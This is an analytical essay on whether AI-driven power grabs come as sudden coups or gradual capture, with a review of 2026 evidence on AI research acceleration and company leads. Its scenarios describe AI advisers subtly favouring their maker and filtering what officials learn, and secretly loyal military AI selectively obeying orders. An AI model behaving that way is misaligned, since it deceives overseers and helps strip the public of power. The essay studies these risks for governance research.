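Kulveit and colleagues say their argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They are less explicit that it requires progress to continue until AI can replace people in almost all work, including the physical work of soldiers and police officers. They mostly describe what would follow if institutions came to rely less on people, without giving a timetable. In their simplified model of wages, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero within a fixed period. If progress stopped early in that period, while wages were still rising, workers would stay well paid and keep their power to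 strike. A long standstill could therefore weaken the argument more than a fast jump would.

Hadshar stated this condition more directly, telling 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never improved beyond its current level. She would still expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but within the historical range.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis doesn't require superintelligence. In her 2040 example, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, but most remain. She also says that the time axis in her comparison of the two hypotheses is purely illustrative. But her example does depend on companies adopting AI rapidly from the late 2020s, which leaves workers too little time to move into other jobs. Slower adoption would give them more time and weaken that part of the example.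 Her example therefore counts against the idea that writers stress gradual dangers because they expect AI to spread slowly.

In both accounts, capture requires AI to spread faster than institutions adapt to it. If a parliament needs five years to write good laws, a capture that takes three years might succeed, while one that takes fifteen might fail. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to keep up, but a forecast of slow AI progress isn't enough to show that they will.

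Slow progress allows more time for dependence on AI to grow, but also more time for other events to interrupt the capture, and neither account includes an estimate of how likely an interruption is. If each year brought a 5% chance of a coup, a revolution, a major war or a leap in AI that changed the course of events, a three-year capture would have about an 86% chance of finishing without interruption, while a fifteen-year capture would have only about a 46% chance.

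## Cases where speed and route come apart

A person can expect fast AI progress without expecting a coup, and slow progress doesn't rule one out. The grid below separates the speed of capability gains from the speed of diffusion. As before, a capability takeoff is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes years or decades. Diffusion is fast here if most ministries, large firms and armed forces come to depend on AI within about five years, and slow if that takes decades.

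| | Fast diffusion | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capability takeoff | Favours seizure, though a very quick capture is also possible | Favours seizure by insiders, who have few automated systems to take over |
| Slow capability takeoff | Favours capture, though a head of state might still seize power | Favours neither strongly; slow capture if ownership is concentrated and laws don't keep up |

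Sudden seizure is easiest when AI progress and adoption are both fast. Insiders at the leading developer then have far better AI than anyone else, and the army and the telephone network already run on software those insiders might be able to control. But the same conditions could also shorten a gradual capture from fifteen years to three, so they don't determine which route a power grab takes.

If capability jumps while diffusion is slow, the insiders have the same advantage but much less to use it on. They can't take over an army whose weapons need human crews, so they would have to persuade officials or secretly build their own force. Their advantage might also be too narrow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad abilities that matter to the wider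 economy. AI could improve very quickly at the narrow ones without improving much at the broad ones. A company with such AI would be years ahead in AI research but perhaps hardly ahead in strategy or weapons design.

With a slow takeoff and fast diffusion, rivals stay close and every office soon has AI of similar quality. Institutions come to depend on AI even though nobody has a large lead. Power may still become concentrated. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar agreed with the interviewer Qureshi's suggestion that executives of several evenly matched companies might hold power jointly, and added that a group of officials or the committee of an international project could do the same.

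When AI progress and the power grab are both slow, institutions have the most time to adapt, and AI adds least to the dangers they already face. Leaders can still weaken a democracy, as they have done without AI.

### Whether the two speeds move together

The mixed corners of the grid matter only if capability and diffusion can advance at different speeds. In April 2026, the research organisation RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasts about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The review treats takeoff and diffusion as separate questions and calls the link between them "contested".

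People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think developers will deploy each improvement, and everyone will see its effects, before the next major advance. Those who expect a rapid takeoff think AI might instead speed up its own development inside a laboratory before it changes much outside. Some of them find this especially worrying because outsiders would see little until the developer decided to release something.

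The speed of diffusion is also disputed. Some expect it to be rapid because very capable AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job. Others reply that liability, regulation, public opposition and a shortage of robots would hold back even superhuman AI. Sarma and colleagues doubt that today's adoption figures can settle this, because much more capable systems might fare differently against the same obstacles.

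AI progress and the economic change it brings can move at different speeds, but the best-known argument about AI's future makes the two look like one. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the AI 2027 team expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research, while their co-writers, Narayanan and Kapoor, expect gradual, year-on-year economic gains. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 side argues against slow diffusion and, separately, against strict speed limits on AI progress. A reader who follows only this exchange will mostly see fast progress paired with fast economic change, and slow progress with slow change. But Sarma and colleagues also describe "economic skeptics", who may expect human-level AI soon and still think the economy will take decades to change.

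Sarma and colleagues cite Jeffrey Ding's argument that, in past technological revolutions, the balance between great powers shifted towards countries that spread a technology widely, whether or not they had pioneered it. If the same holds for AI, a laboratory's lead may matter less than it seems. This counts more against world domination by a single laboratory than against a coup, because plotters need only a brief advantage over their own government.

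A developer can also deliberately make AI spread more slowly than it improves, by keeping its best AI for internal use. This is much more useful to people planning a power grab than slow diffusion caused by cautious hospitals and old computers.

### A fast takeoff that ends in capture

Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, describes a scenario that begins with an intelligence explosion but involves no coup. In 2029, a fictional American company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, begin their own intelligence explosions within months. The American government fears that China will use its industrial base to overtake the United States, so it puts all American AI development under Project Fortress, a classified council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex uses its early lead to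 win three of the nine seats and to supply the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the combined firm 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to collapse and to China pulling ahead, and the proposal goes no further. All the council's AI runs on Apex technology and favours Apex in subtle ways that less advanced models can't detect. By 2035, the executives are powerful enough to seize the council outright but "don't need to", because AI from Apex and Paradox drafts most of the council's proposals, evaluates the options and filters what the other members learn.

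A leader with a brief advantage has to use it before rivals catch up, but that doesn't explain why it would choose a single decisive act such as a coup. Apex has a head start of only months, and uses it to get seats and a supply contract that last longer than the lead. The patents and favourable regulations discussed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would also outlast a technical lead.

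Economic change in the scenario is much slower than the explosion in capability. The American economy triples by 2035 while other nations stagnate. If the growth began in 2029, it averages about 20% a year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so world output would have risen by only half by 2035. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires it to double within four years. World output alone might therefore show no takeoff, slow or fast, by 2035.

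Political choices matter at least as much as speed in this scenario. By putting every American project under one council, the government removes the independent competitors that might have inspected Apex's systems. A government that kept the projects separate would have faced the same explosion with better protection. Hadshar's article describes the scenario as very stylised, and China's apparent stagnation by 2035 is hard to believe, since Chinese developers start their own explosions within months of Apex. But the capture doesn't depend on China's stagnation, because Apex only needs to control the advice that reaches the council.

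The executives' unused ability to seize power still matters because they could take over openly if the other members discovered the bias and tried to replace Apex's systems. Exposing the executives might therefore not be enough to remove them. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours about a similar case, in which an executive with secretly loyal AI throughout a government might never order a takeover and could just have the systems ignore some orders and follow others.

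### A slow build-up that ends in one night

A sudden seizure of power can also happen without an intelligence explosion. Suppose the invented republic's army has 100,000 combat posts and gives 10,000 of them to AI systems each year. Five suppliers share the contracts equally, and none is ever more than a few months ahead of the others. Each year's systems are slightly better than the last. The defence ministry requires all five suppliers to make systems that follow any order the president authorises, so that the equipment works together. Parliament approves this in the first year because its members trust the president, and nobody reconsiders it later.

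In year ten, a different president loses an election and refuses to leave. That night, the president orders the army to surround parliament and the courts, and the systems from all five suppliers obey. By morning, the president controls the capital. The army's AI is no better that night than it was a week earlier. The final act is quick because it takes only an order, but the country has spent ten years building an army that would follow it.

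Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that a few people could gain exclusive access to advanced AI gradually, as a lead builds up, or rapidly, through an intelligence explosion. Access can also change instantly if somebody hacks AI systems, gives them particular loyalties, or takes control of them through policy, force or coercion. An instant change doesn't require AI to be improving at all.

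Having five suppliers gives no protection in this example, because the danger comes from a rule they all follow. If one supplier had built its systems to refuse illegal orders inside the country, its 20,000 machines would have stayed in their depots while the other 80,000 surrounded parliament. Those 20,000 could have stopped the president only by fighting, and few legislatures would want to let machines decide when to fight.

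The president might have been able to act after seven years instead of ten. By then 30,000 soldiers would remain, and most of them might stand aside if the coup already seemed to have succeeded. Sarma and colleagues also describe a view of takeoff that would leave plenty of time for such a build-up. On that view, a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence, because new ideas become harder to find or hardware and data run short. Armies could spend those years replacing soldiers with AI that was just good enough to do the job.

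Ten years is also long enough for parliament to require a second signature on every domestic order. It might not do so, because the danger of requiring only one depends on who is president. With elections every four years, the republic would vote two or three times during the build-up, and a new president would inherit the same rule that had seemed safe under the last one.

### Deliberate or emergent

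Since a fast takeoff can end in capture and a slow one in seizure, accounts of power grabs might be easier to sort by something other than speed. In September 2025, Hadshar suggested that the distinction between deliberate power-seeking and emergent change, which nobody plans, matters more than the one between sudden and gradual. She gave counterexamples to the usual pairing of deliberate with sudden and emergent with gradual. A very deliberate power grab could unfold gradually, through several years of backsliding. And most people could lose power quickly without anyone intending it, for example if a competitive race led to the release of extremely persuasive AI that soon left people unable to think clearly.

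The second counterexample may also be neither a seizure nor a capture. It isn't a seizure, because nobody intends it. It is a capture only if somebody ends up in control, and perhaps nobody would after a collapse in public reasoning.

Hadshar's distinction is useful for choosing safeguards. She told 80,000 Hours that checking AI models for secret loyalties would help prevent a coup by secretly loyal military AI, but would do little about gradual disempowerment. This is true however long the plotters need.

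Sorting power grabs by intent, however, leaves out how long people have to respond. A five-year campaign to fill the courts with supporters and an overnight coup are both deliberate. Judges, journalists and voters have some chance of stopping the campaign, but a coup with an automated army may be over before any of them can act, so protections against it have to be in place beforehand.

Intent is also hard to observe. In *Extreme power concentration*, AI advisers might favour the company that built them because somebody trained them to, or because nobody thought about how training could skew their advice. A council member receiving the advice couldn't tell which. An auditor could at least measure how many of a ministry's decisions depended on one supplier, and how quickly that number was rising. Motives can also change. Executives who never meant to run a country might discover that they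 could, and then start planning to do it.

Hadshar described a spectrum from emergent to deliberate concentration of power and expected most scenarios to contain some of both. At the time, she saw no obvious reason to think emergent concentration was less bad. When she spoke to 80,000 Hours that December, she was still unsure how to draw the distinction, since it might make sense to treat some structural forces as adversaries. But if she had to choose, she found it more worrying when powerful people actively try to concentrate power, which she thought would probably happen.

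Her distinction would also change which evidence matters. We can learn a good deal from measurements of AI progress about how much warning a country might get, but almost nothing about who wants to rule it.

### When one route prepares the other

A country could also go through both routes in turn. *Extreme power concentration* describes several ways they reinforce each other. Concentrated wealth makes it easier for the richest people to gain political influence and prepare a power grab. Confusion makes it harder for everyone else to organise against them. A successful power grab makes it easier to collect more wealth and control what people hear.

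Capture could make a coup easier. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of twenty officials, each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop it. There is about a 12% chance that none of them refuses. If agencies have already replaced fifteen of the twenty with AI, perhaps just to save money, and the AI follows the plotters' orders, the chance rises to about 59%. Real officials watch one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but plotters would still benefit from having fewer people to win over.

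Seizure can also speed up a later capture. Hadshar's article points out that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today. A power grab could therefore be one step in a long process or, if power was already very concentrated, the last step. After a coup in the republic, the tax office and the courts would still be full of people who could delay or disobey. With no parliament to object, the new rulers could replace them with AI within two or three years, whereas an elected government might have waited fifteen years for them to retire.

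Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration helps separate these stages. It requires a few people to acquire power through AI, use it to disempower most others, and entrench the result so that nobody can reverse it. Each stage can happen at a different speed. Apex gains its advantage within months and spends years making its position permanent. The republic takes ten years to build its obedient army. The president needs one night to use it, but must still entrench the result.

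Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects power grabs will often come at the end of a long, messy process. By then, the group taking power might be a new kind of organisation made up of people and AI, and plans to protect today's governments from coups might no longer apply. If she is right, one author could write about the final seizure and another about the years before it, and both could be describing the same power grab. They would disagree about when to intervene, even if they agreed on every forecast about AI progress.

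### What is left of the link

The link between fast progress and sudden seizure holds best when the plotters run an AI company, since a head of state already has authority over the army. Davidson and colleagues consider the risk of a coup especially serious if one project has substantially more powerful AI than its competitors, or if armed forces deploy fully autonomous AI. Takeoff speed directly affects the size of a project's lead, but military deployment depends mainly on what armies choose to buy.

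The other half of the claim, that slow diffusion leads to capture, needs more correction. Slow diffusion makes capture harder to notice, but it also delays it, because institutions can't depend on AI they haven't adopted. Slow growth in capability is a better reason to expect capture, because it lowers the chance that someone gains a large enough advantage to stage a coup before gradual capture is complete. Anyone who expects capture because AI will spread slowly still has to explain why institutions wouldn't use the extra time to adapt.

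Someone who became convinced that an intelligence explosion would begin next year would have reason to worry more about both a coup and a bargain like Apex's, and could still rank the two dangers as before. To judge which danger was greater, they would need to know whether the government was likely to merge its AI projects and who could give orders to its army.

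## What the evidence of 2026 says about progress, leads and adoption

An intelligence explosion requires AI progress to keep getting faster. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, powerful AI would arrive sooner, but no company would gain the runaway advantage that makes a seizure easiest. Measurements that companies and outside researchers published in late 2026 show that progress has sped up. It is much less clear that progress will keep accelerating, or that any one company is increasing its lead over the rest.

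### How fast AI is improving

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic from the inside and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

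The main published evidence of the speed of progress is AECI, Anthropic's version of a scale that combines many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index covers well-specified tasks, so it may be a poor guide to messier work such as planning a political campaign or a coup.

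METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

A simpler explanation for the faster progress, which needs no feedback loop, is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason this way. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a speedup on three of four measures. The exception was a test in which models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers hadn't focused their recent training on such conditions.

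nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that has since taken up the METR assessment, looked at each company separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the industry as a whole isn't moving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may just have mastered reasoning models a year later than OpenAI.

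Each explanation could be right about a different period. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. But faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Anthropic needs ever more research effort to maintain its new pace. METR believes AI now supplies most of that additional effort.

OpenAI's data show a much larger change in a narrower measure. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then roughly seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. METR's range for the ratio is 4 to 10, according to a Chinese news report,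 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

This doesn't mean that AI's abilities are improving seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this is partly because pretraining loss doesn't reflect a later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 has almost the same loss as the earlier GPT-4o, but it scores 142.5 on Anthropic's index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 137. METR also noted that capability scores had not accelerated nearly as much as loss.

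The change may also be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. OpenAI's loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which makes the later ratio look dramatic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the company tested its models on a small sample. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it.

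Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published in response, show a smaller speedup. They fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 they fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, which is 2.4 times as fast. The two companies' losses aren't directly comparable, but a twofold or threefold speedup fits the other evidence much better than a sevenfold one.

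One set of scores hints that the pace is still rising. Three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3, a gain of 10.5 points in about three months. The trend that METR found would have produced a gain of about seven. However, three models, possibly of different sizes, are too few to establish a new trend.

### How much of the research AI does

Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of those ratings. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI automates more than 50% of AI research, governments should revise any plans that assume advanced AI is far off.

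AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. But code that passes a test isn't always good enough to use. METR's *Notes* (2026) describe an experiment in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests.

OpenAI published estimates in November of how often its agents complete research tasks that staff give them. In October, the agents finished about 46% of the tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Staff presumably give agents the tasks they think agents can do, so the success rate across all research would be lower.

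METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might soon change. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude from METR's tests of public models that AI is quickly gaining the skills that AI research needs, and that testers find those skills harder and harder to measure. The better AI gets at research, the less outsiders can learn from these tests about how close it is to doing all of that work.

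Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year. If computing power still adds one, software has to contribute three to double the total from two to four.

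Software progress, in turn, needs both research work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, tripling software progress takes nine times as much research work. Cotra estimates that it takes about four to nine times as much, which she raises to roughly ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speedup.

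Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In a more cautious July estimate in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa reasoned that coding agents alone had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, because its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI.

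### Whether a shortage will slow the loop

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The best argument for a slowdown is that AI can supply more ideas but not the chips to test them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

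(research work)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

Tripling progress would take about 7.4 times as much research work with a fixed amount of computing power, but only three times as much if computing power also tripled. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test therefore has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of Anthropic's speedup falls from 80% to below half.

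METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, but this doesn't rebut Tadepalli's argument, which is about computing power for research. Kaplan's figures are compatible with both views. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations each, because better algorithms have recently improved AI more than bigger training runs have. But Kaplan thinks computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

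If Tadepalli is right, companies will be able to speed up research only about as fast as they can add chips. That would rule out the most extreme intelligence explosions unless AI also found ways to test ideas with much less computing power. Governments could also slow progress by limiting the computing power used for research, which Tadepalli favours. His estimate depends on how much of its computing power Anthropic has devoted to research, which METR didn't verify in its assessment.

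Data could run short too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public text of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than twice as efficient each year. Calculations of how a lead grows usually assume a far larger gain, sixfold a year, though these small experiments left out training after pretraining and whatever companies keep secret.

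Chan and colleagues warn that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, AI can generate its own practice material and check the results, but in a field such as biology, progress may have to wait for real experiments. A shortage of data would therefore slow some abilities much more than others. AI research would be among the last affected, because it is mostly digital and easy to score.

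Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains aren't yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. That seems right for the research loop. The case for a bottleneck gives more reason to doubt that progress will reach ten times the normal pace than to expect it to slow back to normal.

### How far ahead the leader is

Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's index. OpenAI's public models were about two months behind, since GPT-6.2 Astra reached 176.4 in November and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had scored 177.4 in September. The true gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public.

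Leads this small can disappear quickly. In Epoch AI's records, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back sixteen days later. Their margins of error overlapped, so it wasn't certain which was better. OpenAI overtook its rivals when its progress sped up in 2024, and Anthropic took the lead when its own progress sped up a year later. In both cases, rapid progress helped a company overtake its rivals, whereas according to the argument for seizure, it should help whoever is already in front.

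By the formula for turning a lead into a capability gap, a two-month lead at twice the normal pace of progress makes the leader about 1.8 times as efficient as its follower. At ten times the normal pace, the same two-month lead would make it about 20 times as efficient. That would be a huge commercial advantage, but far smaller than the 7,800-fold gap in the earlier example of a six-month lead.

This combination of fast progress and small leads doesn't match the usual account of either route. In the argument for seizure, fast progress gives one project a lead that no one else can close. In the argument for gradual capture, rivals stay close, but institutions have a decade or more to become dependent or to adapt. In 2026, rivals were close, but institutions had much less time than that. No company had the advantage it would need to defeat a state, and parliaments faced AI that was improving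 about twice as fast as it had been two years earlier.

Short leads also make it harder for a company to slow down without falling behind. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is most of a two-month lead. Unless its rivals also slow down, a company that delays this long may soon have to choose between caution and first place.

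A close race could also leave the executives of several companies holding power jointly, as Hadshar accepted. They could agree on what to release and what to tell governments, and rivalry would protect the public only while at least one of them saw more profit in breaking the agreement.

### What insiders can use

Anthropic's strongest internal model, which its staff were using in November, scored 186.3, or 6.9 points above the best model the company had released. That is more than twice the gap between the two companies' public models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the trend in METR's data at 29 points a year, so 6.9 points is worth about three months of progress. Anthropic's internal model from September already scored higher on this index than anything the company had released by 4 December.

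OpenAI is in a similar position. Its unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the recent rate of decline, that difference is about ten weeks of progress. Staff at both companies therefore have AI that is two or three months ahead of what the public can use.

At today's pace, that advantage is modest, but at ten times the normal pace, three months would produce the 90-fold gap calculated earlier. A rival developer allowed to inspect the leader's models could use AI nearly as good as the leader's own to do it, while a court, a newspaper or a parliamentary committee would have to rely on the public version.

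Companies sometimes restrict AI for good reasons. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic gave access to its own staff and a few outside customers, and then to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

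The AI-enabled coups report recommends giving powerful cyber tools to defenders first. But a private company chose the defenders, and a government, opposition party or election authority that it left out would have had to wait. The same restriction can protect a bank from criminals while leaving a legislature with weaker tools than a company's engineers have. The protection is also temporary, since rival developers will probably build equally capable tools, and anyone may eventually be able to download them.

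Governments may not know which models deserve attention. Laws in California and New York impose stricter duties above a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and most of the year's Claude models fell below it, including some that were the best available when they came out. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold ten times lower. A company's own warnings can also come late. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

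Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could test models before release. Amodei has also suggested that a company wait some days before using a new model in its own research. Both measures would help overseers more than faster public release, because they apply to the AI that insiders have now. METR's experience shows the limit of such access, since its evaluators saw the crucial evidence but couldn't publish it.

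### How widely AI has spread

Revenue is one rough measure of adoption. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026.

Most of the apparent acceleration in those figures could come from the faster-growing company making up more of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been multiplying by three or four each year and Anthropic's by about ten. Suppose one company starts with 90% of the revenue and triples it every year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.9 in the third, although neither company has sped up. Adoption is very rapid and may continue at that rate, but it needn't be accelerating.

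Revenue figures also don't show how much money comes from students' subscriptions and how much from ministries' contracts, or whether those ministries still employ their clerks. Officials could all keep the power to refuse an improper order even if ten million people asked a chatbot for advice, and a tax office could replace all its clerks in a country where hardly anyone else used AI.

AI companies use AI for much of their work but still depend on their key staff. AI wrote most of Anthropic's code by May 2026. In August it led about a quarter of the company's research and development, but it still couldn't do the most important parts of training a model alone. An executive who wanted to misuse the company's AI in late 2026 would therefore have needed researchers who could object, resign or talk to a journalist. If the firms with the best AI and the most expertise in using it haven't replaced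 their key staff, most governments probably haven't either.

Researchers have tended to expect a long interval between capability and adoption. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. This second estimate was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, and changes in wording can shift the answers by ten years or more. The respondents hadn't seen AI carry out a quarter of a leading company's research, so their dates deserve little weight. But the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers expected ministries and firms to be very slow to adopt capable machines.

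### What the findings mean for each route

The small leads are evidence against a coup in which one company builds a secret army or outgrows the state. This conclusion warrants moderate confidence at most, because the comparison covers only public models and a company with a breakthrough would have reason to hide it. A merger of the leading projects, or a government order to combine them, could also create a lead within weeks that competition has so far prevented.

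Secret loyalties have become somewhat easier to hide from the public but no easier to hide from a rival developer. Whether the risk has risen depends on who inspects the models that armies and ministries buy.

AI has gained the hacking abilities a coup would need before armies have become automated enough to be seized by hacking. Mythos Preview makes it more plausible that a few people could break into well-defended systems, but they could take over an army this way only if its weapons no longer needed human crews. A similar attack could still shut down telephones or banks during a political crisis, which might help plotters who already had soldiers on their side.

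For estimating the chance that a head of state will build an army of personally loyal machines, procurement contracts and the rules on who may give orders to military AI would be much more useful than test scores, losses and company revenue, which are almost no help.

Gradual capture by AI firms looks more likely than it would have if progress had slowed, because useful systems and revenue are both growing quickly. This conclusion is weaker than the one about leads, because capture depends on replacement, while the revenue figures mostly measure use. Close competition should still let a government change suppliers. If capture happens, it is more likely to involve several companies that governments can't do without than one company in control, and it may well take less than the fifteen years it took in the invented republic.

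## How to test a framework for an unstated speed assumption

An author may stress coups because they expect a fast takeoff, or for reasons that would apply at any speed.

### Other reasons for stressing one route

In *New 80k problem profile* (2025), a forum post announcing her 80,000 Hours article on extreme power concentration, Hadshar gives a sample of the disagreements among people who worry about the subject. The sample doesn't include takeoff speed. Some people most fear the head of an AI company, and others a head of state. Some expect people to seize power deliberately, while others expect economic forces to empower a few people who may not even be trying. Some worry only about rule by one person or a very small group, and others would also worry if thousands of people held unchecked power.

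An interest in deliberate plots is especially easy to mistake for a belief in fast progress. A commenter on Hadshar's *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* (2025) suggested that her distinction between deliberate and emergent change was about time. She replied that the two were "pretty correlated" but not the same, and gave the example of a cabal of politicians with a ten-year plan to make their country a dictatorship and then take over the rest of the world. Few plots take that long, so an author who studies plotters will mainly describe sudden events, whatever they think about the speed of AI progress.

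Authors also disagree about which outcome would be worst. *New 80k problem profile* mentions an argument that rule by one person is especially bad, because a single dictator might have very unusual values or never think hard about what is right, and so lose most of the value of the future. If so, Hadshar writes, power grabs look like the most important route to that outcome, since one person is unlikely to end up in charge without one. Someone could accept this argument and therefore stress seizure, even while expecting AI to improve slowly for decades. Hadshar relies more on common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor. She adds that even if rule by one person is the main harm, the best time to prevent it may be early on, while it still looks like a gradual erosion of checks and balances.

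Some authors may write about the problems they think people can fix. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar says that work on alignment audits (checks for hidden aims in a model) and on security inside AI companies is quite tractable. But she fears that structural forces, such as AI replacing human workers, may be too strong to change. A researcher who agreed with her could spend a career on secret loyalties and still think gradual capture more likely.

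Hadshar warns in the same article that publicity about power grabs could give ambitious people ideas, and she recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration". A writer who follows this advice may seem to expect gradual change when they chose the wording only as a precaution.

Or the authors may have divided up the subject. Hadshar considers *AI-Enabled Coups*, *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* the best work on the subject so far, but notes that each analyses only some of the possible scenarios.

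### Changing only the speed

Readers can check the argument by changing only the assumed speed of AI progress, though they can rarely find out why an author chose a subject.

1. List each route to power in the text and the conclusion it supports.
2. Write down what each route needs, such as a large capability gap, an automated army, or years for officials to become dependent on AI.
3. Change the speed of capability takeoff, then the speed of diffusion, and leave everything else as it was.
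4. See which routes no longer work, and whether the conclusion survives without them.
5. Look for a place where the author says that the conclusion depends on speed.

If the conclusion fails and the author never mentions speed as a condition, the account has an unstated speed assumption.

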